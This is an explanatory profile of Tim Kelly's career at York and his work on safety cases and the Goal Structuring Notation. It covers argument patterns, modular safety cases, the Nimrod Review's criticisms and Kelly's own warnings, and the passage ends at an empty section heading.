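# Tim Kelly: his career and his work on safety cases and the Goal Structuring Notation

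## How did Tim Kelly come to work on safety cases, and what posts did he hold?

Tim Kelly is a British computer scientist who spent twenty-five years at the University of York studying how engineers argue that a dangerous system is safe enough to use. Engineers know him mainly for the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws such an argument as a diagram showing each claim, the reasoning behind it and the supporting evidence. Colleagues at York had started on the notation before he arrived, and his doctoral thesis gave it a settled meaning and a method for using it. In the SCSC Newsletter's *60 Seconds with…Tim Kelly* (2020), a short interview for a British club of safety engineers, Kelly said his part in GSN was what he was proudest of in his career. By then he had published over 150 papers and left York for the Church of England.

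A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people, such as an aircraft engine controller or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. In many British industries, the people who build or run the system have to make the case for this themselves. They produce a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

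### From prescriptive codes to safety cases

Under the older approach, the regulator wrote prescriptive codes of technical requirements, for instance on how to construct a pressure vessel, and a company claimed safety by meeting them. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review that Kelly co-wrote, reports complaints that this approach encouraged bureaucratic safety management in which people might not properly understand the risks, and that it could hold back industries that depended on new technology. Under the goal-based alternative, the regulator sets the goal and the company must show that it has met it. Kelly gave further reasons for the change in his lecture slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011). Codes leave out the rationale for their requirements, and a system's developers know more about it than the regulator does, which is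 a reason to make them do the explaining.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). Kelly started the history in his slides with the accident at the Windscale nuclear site in that decade. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases much later, after the destruction of Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put some of the inquiry's principal recommendations into law. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, with some transitional arrangements.

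The industry knew well before then that the rules would change. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), safe operation had once depended on a rigid set of rules that inspectors enforced on every installation. Now operators had to identify all the hazards on their own platforms, show how they would control the risks, and get the authorities to approve a safety case. Sujan and colleagues report that Cullen thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they have been systematic and thorough, and only secondarily meet regulatory requirements.

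The railways also came to require safety cases after a major accident. The Clapham rail crash in London happened in 1988, the same year as Piper Alpha, and the Railway (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1994. (Kelly's slides date both accidents to the 1990s, the decade of the regulations.) Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, argued that in both cases the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly, although standards existed and the companies were not wholly ignorant of safety.

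Sujan and colleagues found that accidents drove the adoption of safety cases, but that each industry was also going through large economic, organisational and technological changes and wanted more flexible regulation. In defence, the notable change came in 1996, when the Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into the second issue of Defence Standard 00-56, its safety management standard. The new approach also confused people, and the HSE acknowledged difficulties at major chemical sites over "reasonably practicable", the test of whether a company has done enough to control a risk.

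### Kelly's definition

By the time of his 2003 paper, many industries required safety cases, but Kelly thought it was far from clear what made a good one or how to construct it. His definition, meant to capture the core of the various official ones, was that a safety case has to give its readers "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that using the system in a given context is acceptably safe. The system can be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures.

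Kelly used *argument* to mean the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. He had reviewed a number of safety cases and often found this reasoning neglected. A safety case might contain hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one) but very little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess. Kelly held that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that evidence needs an argument to explain it.

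The same paper gives a short example of what he wanted. A system has to satisfy a principle called defence in depth. Its safety case claims that it does so in two ways: several physical barriers separate the source of the hazard from the environment, and a protection system guards those barriers and limits the effects if one fails. Each claim refers to the section that contains its evidence, and a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to challenge.

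The word *acceptably* is in the definition because nobody can achieve absolute safety. A safety case has to convince someone that the system is safe enough by some notion of tolerable risk. One example in Kelly's slides is a control system with three hazards. The developers claim to have eliminated the first, kept the probability of the second below one in a million per year, and kept the third below one in a thousand. In this example, one in a million is the limit for a catastrophic hazard, so the third hazard is presumably less severe.

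On *context*, Kelly held that almost any system can be unsafe if people use it in an inappropriate or unexpected way. He invited his readers to try arguing the safety of a house brick, which is harmless in a garden wall but can kill if it falls from a scaffold. A safety case therefore has to specify which version of the system it covers, where the system's boundaries lie, how long the system will be in service, and anything it leaves out, such as sabotage.

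Under this definition, a company can have a document called the Safety Case but no actual safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument. In his slides, Kelly distinguished the safety case, which is the whole justification with all its supporting material, from the safety case report, which is the document that summarises it.

Kelly also objected to leaving the argument until last. He retold the nuclear company BNFL's experience with a plant at Sellafield. The designers had a firm proposal before the safety department saw it. The department found significant hazards, nobody could have made a convincing safety case for the design, and an expensive redesign followed. The second proposal ran into other serious problems in the same way. Only the third attempt, in which the designers treated the safety case as part of the design requirements, produced an acceptable plant. Kelly admitted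 that few practitioners were willing to publicise such failures, so it is hard to say how common they were.

### Derby and Cambridge

In 1991 Kelly started as a sponsored student at the High Integrity Systems and Software Centre, a Rolls-Royce centre in Derby. He told the SCSC Newsletter that software engineering had attracted him at first. He then saw that the software was going into applications such as the Full Authority Digital Engine Controller (FADEC), the computer that runs an aircraft engine. "Full authority" means that the pilot cannot bypass the computer manually, so errors in its software become errors in engine control. Kelly became more interested in making sure that he and his colleagues "got it right", and in the engineering methods that would help them do so.

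He also has a Cambridge degree, listed as an MA in the author's note in his 2003 paper. The note does not give the subject, and neither does his University of York staff page or the notice for *Reasoning about Software Safety Integrity and Assurance*, a talk he gave at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory in 2011. The degree's title does not indicate the subject, because Cambridge grants the MA to its own bachelors of arts some years after they enter the university, whatever they studied. He may have studied there during the three years between starting with Rolls-Royce and arriving at York, since a Cambridge degree usually takes three years and sponsored students often divide their time between a company and a university. This is an inference, as none of these sources dates the degree.

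### The York group and the doctorate

Kelly joined York as a research student in 1994, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a University of York case study written for the 2014 national assessment of research. He worked in the High Integrity Systems Engineering group. John McDermid had set up the group, as Rapita Systems noted when it later appointed him chairman. McDermid had been Professor of Software Engineering at York since 1987, and he headed the computer science department from 2006 to 2012.

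The group studies how to develop safety-critical systems that depend on software, and how to show that they are safe. A recent University of York job advertisement listed the group's main subjects as safety cases, safety analysis, and checking designs with safety in mind. It also mentioned long-established links with companies such as Rolls-Royce and regulators such as the HSE. Those links already existed in the 1990s, when Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register and others were industrial partners in the group's early research on safety arguments. Kelly therefore remained close to Rolls-Royce, his old sponsor, after he moved to York. One of his 1997 papers, Kelly, Bate and colleagues' *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, gives the address of a research centre that Rolls-Royce supported at the university.

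The railway regulations dated from the year he arrived, the offshore ones had been in force for about a year, and companies were finding safety cases hard work to produce. In *Safety Case Development*, a conference paper of September 1995, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid wrote that safety cases were growing in size and cost because systems were becoming more integrated and complex while certification standards were becoming more stringent. They proposed going back to how and why people build safety cases, to find a way of managing the complexity.

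McDermid may have supervised Kelly's doctorate, since he led the group and co-authored several of Kelly's papers between 1995 and 1998, but neither York's accounts of the research nor Kelly's short biographies name the supervisor. Kelly recalled being advised in those years to start with an idea "that seems simple, because it probably isn't", but did not name who gave him the advice.

Sources also differ on the date of the thesis. Kelly's own reference list gives 1998, while the University of York case study gives 1998 in one place and 1999 in another. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library*, a reading list on safety cases, lists the thesis as York report YCST 99/05. Most likely, Kelly finished it in 1998 and the department issued it as a report the following year.

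Habli and two colleagues, all at York, credit Kelly and McDermid, together with Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard, with the most notable work in establishing the conceptual basis of safety cases in the 1990s. Loyalty to York may have influenced their judgment, though they give Adelard equal credit.

### Posts at York

According to the 2014 case study, Kelly was a research student, then a Research Fellow, Lecturer, Senior Lecturer and Professor. It does not date these posts, and other documents give only some of the dates. The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, a case study for the next national assessment, in 2021, shows that the university employed him from January 1998 to June 2019. The research fellowship therefore probably began in January 1998, at about the time he was finishing his thesis. According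 to his staff page, he had lectured on academic and industrial courses since 1995, the year York started its master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering.

By 2003 Kelly was a Lecturer in critical systems engineering and deputy director of the Rolls-Royce centre at York. The notice for his talk at Cambridge in February 2011 listed him as a Senior Lecturer and mentioned his role in a software programme funded by the Ministry of Defence.

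Kelly most likely became a professor between early 2011 and the autumn of 2013, though no source gives the year. If the Cambridge notice was up to date, he was not yet a professor on 23 February 2011. The 2014 case study says that he "is now Professor", and York collected the citation figures for that document on 13 September 2013. His title was Professor in High Integrity Systems, and York still listed him as a professor when his employment there ended in June 2019.

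## What did Kelly contribute to the Goal Structuring Notation?

Kelly defined what GSN's symbols meant and wrote down a method for using them, though he did not invent the notation on his own. With McDermid, he also worked out how to update an argument when something changes and how to reuse a good one.

Engineers might credit Kelly with more than this because his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, is the usual source to cite for GSN. The University of York case study reports that by September 2013 Google Scholar had counted 325 citations of the thesis, compared with 49 for the 1994 paper in which McDermid set out the idea of goal structuring. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 also cites the thesis.

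Kelly's own account is more modest. In Astah's *Visualizing Safety Cases*, an interview on the website of a company that sells GSN software, he credited the High Integrity Systems Engineering group with the notation and said that "a group of us came up with it". His early papers fit this account. *Safety Case Patterns*, which he wrote with McDermid in 1998, refers readers to the 1995 paper by Wilson and colleagues for details of GSN. By 2003 Kelly was citing his thesis instead.

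### What York had before Kelly

The group's work on safety arguments began with the ASAM project (A Safety Argument Manager) and continued with ASAM-II. In ASAM, the researchers tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work directly to industrial safety cases. Toulmin had studied how people argue in practice, outside formal logic. In his model, a claim rests on grounds, which are specific facts. A warrant is the general rule that allows the step from the grounds to the claim, and backing is the reason to trust the warrant. For example, an engineer might claim that a relief valve will open in service, on the grounds that it opened at the right pressure in a hundred tests. The warrant is that valves which pass this test work in service, and the backing might be years of maintenance records.

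This suits a single step of reasoning, but a safety case contains many. According to the University of York, the industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction, with broad claims at the top and detail further down. The group found a way to do this in goal-based requirements engineering, in which engineers work out what a system must do by breaking large goals into smaller ones. One example was KAOS, developed by Axel van Lamsweerde and others. Kelly described GSN in the Astah interview as a fusion of the two sources.

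At least two papers on goal structuring came out of York without Kelly's name on them: McDermid's 1994 paper and *No More Spineless Safety Cases*, a 1995 conference paper by Wilson, McDermid and two colleagues. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the current definition of the notation, dates GSN's origin to the ASAM-II project in the early 1990s. Rolls-Royce was a partner in that project and was sponsoring Kelly at the time, so he may have known of the work before he moved to York, but none of these sources records him taking part in it.

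### From the 1995 paper to the thesis

Kelly wrote his first paper on the notation with Wilson and McDermid in 1995. The notation already had goals, strategies, justifications and solutions. It also had constraints, models, choices and criteria, which are not among the six core elements of GSN today. Kelly and his co-authors gave eight principles for building an argument, starting with the customer's and regulator's safety requirements as top-level goals and ending with the detailed analyses that show whether the system meets them.

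Their main example, an experimental computer-aided braking system for cars, shows how loose the notation still was. The top goal, "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System", is an instruction, and so is a lower goal for the engineers to carry out a hazard study. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it is hard to say what evidence would settle it. Kelly's 2003 paper also has an argument about a car braking system, but its top goal is that the system is acceptably safe in normal operation, which a reviewer can dispute. Kelly was already writing his goals as claims in February 1997, the date on one of his safety case patterns. It is not clear whether the change was his idea or a colleague's.

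The University of York case study similarly criticises the early papers for lacking a definitive account of the notation, although they established the concepts. When companies such as Rolls-Royce tried the notation, the results were promising but inconsistent. Kelly's thesis gave the symbols a clear meaning and explained step by step how to build an argument with them, and the method became an essential part of GSN training. York wrote the case study to show the value of its own research, so some of the praise may be generous. But the university had no obvious reason to favour the thesis over McDermid's paper, and the braking example supports the criticism of the early work.

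Sources cite the thesis with different dates and subtitles. Some date it 1998 and others 1999. The current GSN standard gives 1988, three years before Kelly started at Rolls-Royce. This misprint was already in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018). Kelly's own reference list gives the subtitle as *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, while the York case study has *Development* in place of *Management*.

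### The elements

Kelly objected to prose because it often hid the argument. His 2003 paper reproduces a passage from a real safety case in which the reader has to look up assumptions in one document and a numbered hazard in another, and then learns that the project still needs to introduce some operating limits. He thought the biggest problem with free text was ensuring that everyone involved understood the argument the same way.

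GSN has six core elements, each with its own shape:

| Element | Shape | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim breaks down into smaller claims | Argument by elimination of all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that the reader needs to interpret a claim or strategy | List of identified hazards |
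| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author leaves unsupported | Engineers have identified all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | A safety standard permits this approach |

Solid-headed arrows run down the page from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not yet developed that part of the argument. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

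If a goal has two sub-goals, the author is asserting that the goal is true if both sub-goals are. A strategy explains this step but adds nothing to the logic, so an engineer should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares a strategy to a note between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y". Dividing by y only works if y is not zero, and in GSN an assumption would record that kind of condition.

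A tidy GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. The standard states that GSN only documents what the author asserts, and that readers have to judge whether the support is adequate.

### The six steps, applied to a press

Kelly's 2003 paper includes a finished argument about the control system of an industrial press, a machine that could trap an operator's hand. He did not explain in the paper how he built the argument, but the six steps from his thesis, which the standard reprints with his permission, fit the argument well.

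1. **Identify the goal.** The top goal is that the control system's logic is fault free. This covers only the logic. The standard applies the six steps to a wider argument, in which the top goal is that a press is acceptably safe to operate at a particular plant.

2. **State the basis for the goal.** The reader needs to know which control system the claim is about, and a context element can point to its design. "Fault free" can do without a definition at this stage, because the rest of the argument will supply one. The standard treats the word "safe" in the same way.

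3. **Identify a strategy.** Kelly used two. One is to argue that the control system satisfies all its safety requirements, and the other is to argue that it is free of all the software hazards that engineers have identified. The second is useful because a system can meet every written requirement and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid.

4. **State the basis for the strategy.** The second strategy depends on a list of identified software hazards, so the diagram includes that list as context. If the list is incomplete, the argument can look sound and still miss a danger. The author could add an assumption that the list is complete, which would at least show reviewers where to push.

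5. **Elaborate the strategy.** Here the engineer writes the claims that the strategy calls for. The requirements lead to three: the press halts if its controls jam on; it aborts if the operator releases the controls before the point of no return, after which it can no longer stop; and the control system halts safely and sounds a klaxon after any single component failure. The hazards lead to two more. The press can close unexpectedly, or open unexpectedly after the point of no return, only as a result of component failure.

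6. **Identify the solution.** When a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly, the engineer cites the evidence. For the claim about unexpected closing, Kelly cited a fault tree analysis and the results of tests directed at the hazard.

The fault tree evidence consists of cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the event at the top of the tree, in this case a hand trapped in the press because of a command error. If every cut set includes a component failure, faulty logic alone cannot cause the accident.

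Most claims need more than one pass. After step 5, the engineer returns to step 1 with each new claim and asks whether it needs breaking down further. For the jammed controls, a more detailed claim is that one of the failure transitions in the press's programmable controller depends on the button signal staying on. An engineer can check this against the controller's state machine, a model of the states the controller can be in and what moves it from one to another.

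Sometimes the engineer reaches the bottom of the diagram and finds that the evidence does not exist or does not fully support the claim. If the engineer can't find better evidence, the standard recommends weakening the claim until the existing evidence supports it, then working back up the diagram to check every claim that depended on the stronger version.

Kelly also used GSN before there was any evidence to cite. His 2003 braking example is a preliminary argument, which developers can show to a regulator before the detailed design exists. It has three lines of support: the developers have dealt with the hazards, the system complies with the relevant standards, and it is safer than existing systems. Drawing the argument exposed gaps, such as the need to define "normal operation" and to choose an existing system as the baseline.

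### Withdrawing a piece of evidence

Suppose the press has been in service for some time when the engineers find a mistake in the fault tree and withdraw it. They need to know which claims to review. Kelly and McDermid gave a method for this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, first presented in 1999. Standards already required companies to keep their safety cases up to date but offered little advice on how. From the literature and from talking to Rolls-Royce safety engineers, Kelly and McDermid concluded that people often struggled to see the knock-on effects of a change because ordinary text obscured what depended on what.

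Their method has a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, the engineer puts a cross over the challenged element and follows the arrows upward. For the press, the trace goes like this:

- The fault tree supports the claim that unexpected closing can result only from component failure, so that claim needs review.
- The claim supports the strategy of showing that the system is free of all identified software hazards, so the strategy needs review.
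- The strategy supports the top goal, so the engineer also has to review the claim that the logic is fault free.

Any other claim that relies on the same fault tree also needs review. The claims about jammed controls and early release can stay as they are unless they rely on it too.

The trace is deliberately pessimistic. It finds everything that the change might affect, and the engineer then decides what the change does affect. The hazard-directed tests still support the claim about unexpected closing. But they can only show that the press did not close unexpectedly in the cases tested, and the claim is that only a component failure could make it do so, so the tests alone are probably not enough.

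In the recovery phase, the engineer can look for new evidence, weaken the claim, or restrict the context in which it has to hold. Correcting the fault tree is the obvious choice here, if the corrected version still supports the claim. If the mistake has revealed a real fault in the logic, the engineer has to change the press itself and trace the effects of that change in the same way. The engineer repairs the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

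Kelly and McDermid gave the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One claim in the safety argument is that it responds in less than five seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds. If someone then found a flaw in the analysis tool, the test result would still support the five-second claim by a wide margin, so the engineer could accept a weaker argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid thought it was probably best to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would revise the supporting claim about the worst case and leave the five-second claim alone. They recommended building this kind of slack into arguments through safety margins and independent sources of evidence, and compared a margin to a car's crumple zone.

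A change of context spreads further, because everything below a goal inherits its context. It can also be hard to notice. One of their examples is a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety argument may assume, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will respond to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it automatically, and part of the argument then rests on an assumption that is no longer true, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

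The authors acknowledged the method's limits. A GSN diagram records only some of the dependencies in a safety case. For example, a fault tree may use failure rates from another analysis, and the diagram will not necessarily show that link. The authors also found that software support was vital for anything beyond a trivial example. The reactor case shows that the method works on paper, but they did not test whether engineers who used it caught more problems than engineers who did not.

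### Safety case patterns

Kelly's other main addition was the safety case pattern, a reusable outline of an argument with blanks to complete for each system. He and McDermid presented the idea at a conference in September 1997, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's reading list.

Engineers were already reusing arguments by copying text from old safety cases. Kelly and McDermid thought this was risky. The new system might differ from the old one in a way that undermined a critical assumption, and if an argument turned out to be faulty, nobody could easily tell where else it had been used. Good arguments also got lost, because there was no agreed way to record them.

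Kelly and McDermid adapted the idea of patterns from software design, which had taken it from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander had tried to write down what makes buildings and streets pleasant to use, such as why people sit in some courtyards and avoid others. Programmers then used patterns to record good ways of structuring software. To write patterns for safety arguments, Kelly and McDermid extended GSN with placeholders such as {System X}, symbols for choosing between options, and a way to show that a claim repeats for every hazard or function. Each pattern also needs a written description of its purpose and of where it does and does not apply, because a diagram alone would be too easy to misapply.

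In one simple pattern, the engineer argues that a system is safe because each of its safety-related functions is safe. The engineer must also argue either that the functions don't interact or that their interactions aren't hazardous, a step that someone writing from scratch could easily forget.

Kelly wrote a fuller pattern for the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the test that had caused difficulties at chemical sites. The pattern sorts hazards into three groups:

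- For an intolerable risk, the engineer has to argue that the hazard is gone or that the risk has come down to a lower category.
- A tolerable risk needs three supporting claims: the hazard is a necessary part of something beneficial, the developers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and any further reduction would cost disproportionately more.
- For a negligible risk, it is enough to show that the risk really is negligible.

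An engineer who reduces an intolerable risk to a tolerable one cannot stop there, because the risk must then meet the requirements for tolerable risks.

Engineers reuse the pattern's argument structure and the warnings that come with it. They still have to supply the hazards, the evidence and workable definitions of words like "intolerable" and "disproportionate". Kelly warned that the definitions must cover every level of risk, or the argument could leave out some hazards. He and McDermid were still building up their collection of patterns, which they called a recipe book, and had little experience to report yet. The ALARP pattern lists one known use, the safety argument for an industrial press, and its entry for examples is marked "TBD".

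## How was Kelly's work used in aerospace and defence, and what did critics say?

Safety case patterns let engineers reuse the outline of an argument. Aircraft companies also wanted to keep most of a finished argument when they changed one part of an aircraft, and Kelly worked with them on this from 2000.

He also had close links with the industry as deputy director of the Rolls-Royce University Technology Centre at York. He had probably left this post by 2011, because the notice for his talk at Cambridge that year describes it in the past tense. Airbus, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence also supported research projects that he supervised.

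### Modular safety cases

According to the University of York, the request came from BAE Systems, which builds military aircraft, and QinetiQ, a defence research company. They wanted a cheaper way to certify Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA). In older aircraft, a function such as navigation or fuel gauging typically has its own computer. In IMA, several functions share computers, and engineers can add or move programs later.

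In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, a report for QinetiQ, Kelly (2001) explained why this made certification difficult. Developers traditionally treat the system as complete and fixed, and write one safety case for it. But a main reason for choosing IMA is that the configuration can change during the aircraft's life, and potentially even while the system is running.

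If an aircraft has ten programs, each with two approved versions, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, too many to write a safety case for each. If engineers instead write a separate argument for each version of each program, they need 20 arguments, plus others showing that the shared computers are sound and that the programs work safely together.

A modular safety case divides the argument into modules, each with an interface that lists the claims it offers to other modules and the claims it needs from them. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (2007), which Kelly co-wrote, describes how a contract records the way one module's claims support the argument in another.

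For example, a fuel-gauging program may need the shared computer to run it at least once a second to give the crew an up-to-date reading. The fuel module includes this requirement and refers to a claim in the computer's module, using a GSN symbol called an "away goal". If engineers later fit a new processor, they rewrite the computer's module and check it against the contract. The fuel argument can stay as it is if the new processor still runs the program at least once a second, but the engineers know they have to reopen it if the program runs only once every two seconds.

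This works only if the aircraft's design allows it. If a fault in the navigation program could overwrite the fuel program's memory, a change to navigation could undermine the fuel argument without breaking any contract. Bate and Kelly (2003) therefore argued that designers have to plan for properties such as independence between programs. They presented modular arguments for future modifications as more promising than writing completely new safety cases.

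Companies had long split large safety cases by subsystem. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly discussed the problems with this and borrowed ideas from software design to develop what he called "safety case architecture". In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate, Kelly and colleagues explain that contracts save money in software by making components cheaper to rework, because developers know what constraints each component has to respect.

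The Industrial Avionics Working Group tried modular GSN in a large case study funded by the Ministry of Defence. The trial exposed problems, including in how engineers recorded contracts, and the group worked with Kelly to revise the method. According to York, modular GSN had been the technical basis of the group's certification work for eight years by 2013, and the work won a BAE Systems Chairman's Award in 2007. York gives no figure for the money saved. In 2021 Habli and colleagues still called the wider adoption of modular safety cases an open question.

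### The Software Systems Engineering Initiative

Kelly was also Academic Theme Leader for Dependability in the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a Ministry of Defence software programme that began in March 2008 under the leadership of BAE Systems. The University of York (2008) described it as a "virtual team" of companies and universities, including IBM, QinetiQ and Oxford. Its technical director, McDermid, had helped persuade the government that Britain needed a counterpart to the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Kelly's Cambridge talk covered guidance that he and his colleagues had developed for the programme.

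The talk was about the difficulty of arguing that software is safe. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a mechanical part will fail, and then argue that the risk is low enough. But software doesn't wear out. A program either contains a particular mistake or it doesn't, and Kelly thought it extremely difficult to estimate the probability of failure for anything but a trivial program. Developers usually offer tests or proofs instead, but these leave other doubts, such as whether the engineers modelled the real world adequately, so the argument can end up being about how confident the engineers are rather than about the physical risk.

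Kelly also worked on the "4+1" principles, which he hoped would hold whatever safety standard a project followed. Under the four main principles, developers should:

- define what the software must do to address its part in the system's hazards;
- preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail;
- show that the software meets the requirements;
- identify and deal with any hazardous behaviour of the software.

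The "+1" is that developers' confidence in having met the other principles should match the risk. York's 2021 case study says that the principles are the basis for Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056. McDermid was the lead author of 00-056. In a speech printed by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2020), Kelly acknowledged that the more abstract such principles are, the harder they can be to apply.

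### How widely industry adopted GSN

Most of the adoption figures come from a 2014 case study that York wrote about itself. Research funding was at stake, so York had a strong incentive to present GSN as a success.

The best-known figure is that 75% of UK military aircraft have a safety case based on GSN. York attributes this to Adelard, the safety consultancy, and does not explain how Adelard calculated it. Adelard sells ASCE, a program for drawing safety arguments, and had licensed it to 3,000 users worldwide. It was well placed to know what its defence customers were doing, but it also stood to benefit from a high figure.

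There is direct evidence that GSN was used for at least one aircraft, the RAF's Tornado. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) has an annex that explains the notation so that readers can follow the arguments in the next two annexes. York also lists the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight, which flies the RAF's historic aircraft, and the driverless pods at Heathrow's Terminal 5 as uses of GSN. An international railway handbook of April 2013 called GSN a "useful technique". By York's account, a 2006 manual from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, required GSN arguments in safety case reports.

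As more companies adopted GSN, they needed an agreed definition. York staff set up a GSN user club in 2006, and its 18 meetings up to 2013 drew 117 people from 52 companies. An industry group that York supported published the first GSN Community Standard in November 2011. The group's members included BAE Systems, Thales and the Ministry of Defence. York was also a lead author of two standards from the Object Management Group, an international computing standards body. The Argumentation Metamodel (2010) and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (2013) define a common structure for arguments and show how GSN maps onto it.

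Part 10 of ISO 26262, which York dates to 2012, cites Kelly's thesis. According to a later case study from the University of York, the British committee working on the standard had invited Kelly specifically to draft the safety case material in Part 10. If he drafted the passage that cites the thesis, the citation is better evidence that the committee valued his expertise than that other engineers had independently chosen his method.

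### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes on the government's behalf and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

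Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as calling the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

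In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, was involved, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, although 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230.

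Haddon-Cave said in the speech that the Ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the original manufacturers. But according to the Review's own summary, as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the Ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, with QinetiQ also involved. BAE Systems and QinetiQ were the two companies that had asked York for modular GSN.

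Haddon-Cave did not blame GSN for the accident. York's 2014 case study quotes his statement in the Review that "GSN provides a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument", but leaves out a less flattering mention. In a list of problems with military safety cases in general, he complained that the Ministry's project teams routinely hired consultants who had little practical knowledge of an aircraft and might never have seen one. He said these consultants charged large sums to produce a lot of paperwork in back offices, including "outsized" GSN charts.

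He recommended bringing the work in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major role in it. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety.

In 2017 Haddon-Cave also warned against taking comfort from complexity in GSN, having seen drawings that were yards long and barely held up by Blu-Tack. He thought GSN could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is "fault free" and then sets out to prove it. He cited a paper by Kelly for this point, and the phrase "fault free" matches the top goal of Kelly's argument about the industrial press. Many GSN arguments have a more modest top goal, such as "acceptably safe", but the objection still applies because the author begins with the desired answer.

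A related weakness is that a diagram shows only what its author thought of. The Ministry of Defence's project guide, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, warns that spotting what an argument omits is harder than reviewing what it contains. The Nimrod safety case did not address the missing fire suppression system, and a reviewer who checked only the claims on the page could easily have missed this omission.

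### Kelly's own warnings

Kelly had made some of the same criticisms before the Review came out. In *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases*, Habli and Kelly (2007) argued that a diagram only depicts the argument, and that the integrity of a safety case depends mainly on the quality of its reasoning and the trustworthiness of its evidence. Haddon-Cave later quoted their warning that there can be "an illusion of truth" with GSN and other graphical notations.

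Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave recommended to the nuclear engineers, describes seven traps. Kelly thought the biggest was treating the document as the aim. In an "apologetic" safety case, developers explain away a flaw because redesigning the system would cost too much. Another trap is an imbalance of skills, in which a company has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge one.

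Two of the traps involve GSN directly. An author can write "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and point to the hazard log when the real position is more complicated. A large, colourful diagram can also dazzle people, although the number of boxes or colours is no guide to the quality of the argument. The guide for inspectors at the ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now includes an appendix on the Nimrod Review's "shortcomings and traps".

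Haddon-Cave also shared concerns that McDermid and Kelly had raised about older systems. The two men thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that the developers should have written decades earlier. They wanted engineers to look for today's hazards, starting from how people operate the system, and decide where to spend money on reducing risk. They also recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". This was a change for Kelly, whose examples from 2003 included a claim that a car's braking system was acceptably safe.

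### Separate confidence arguments

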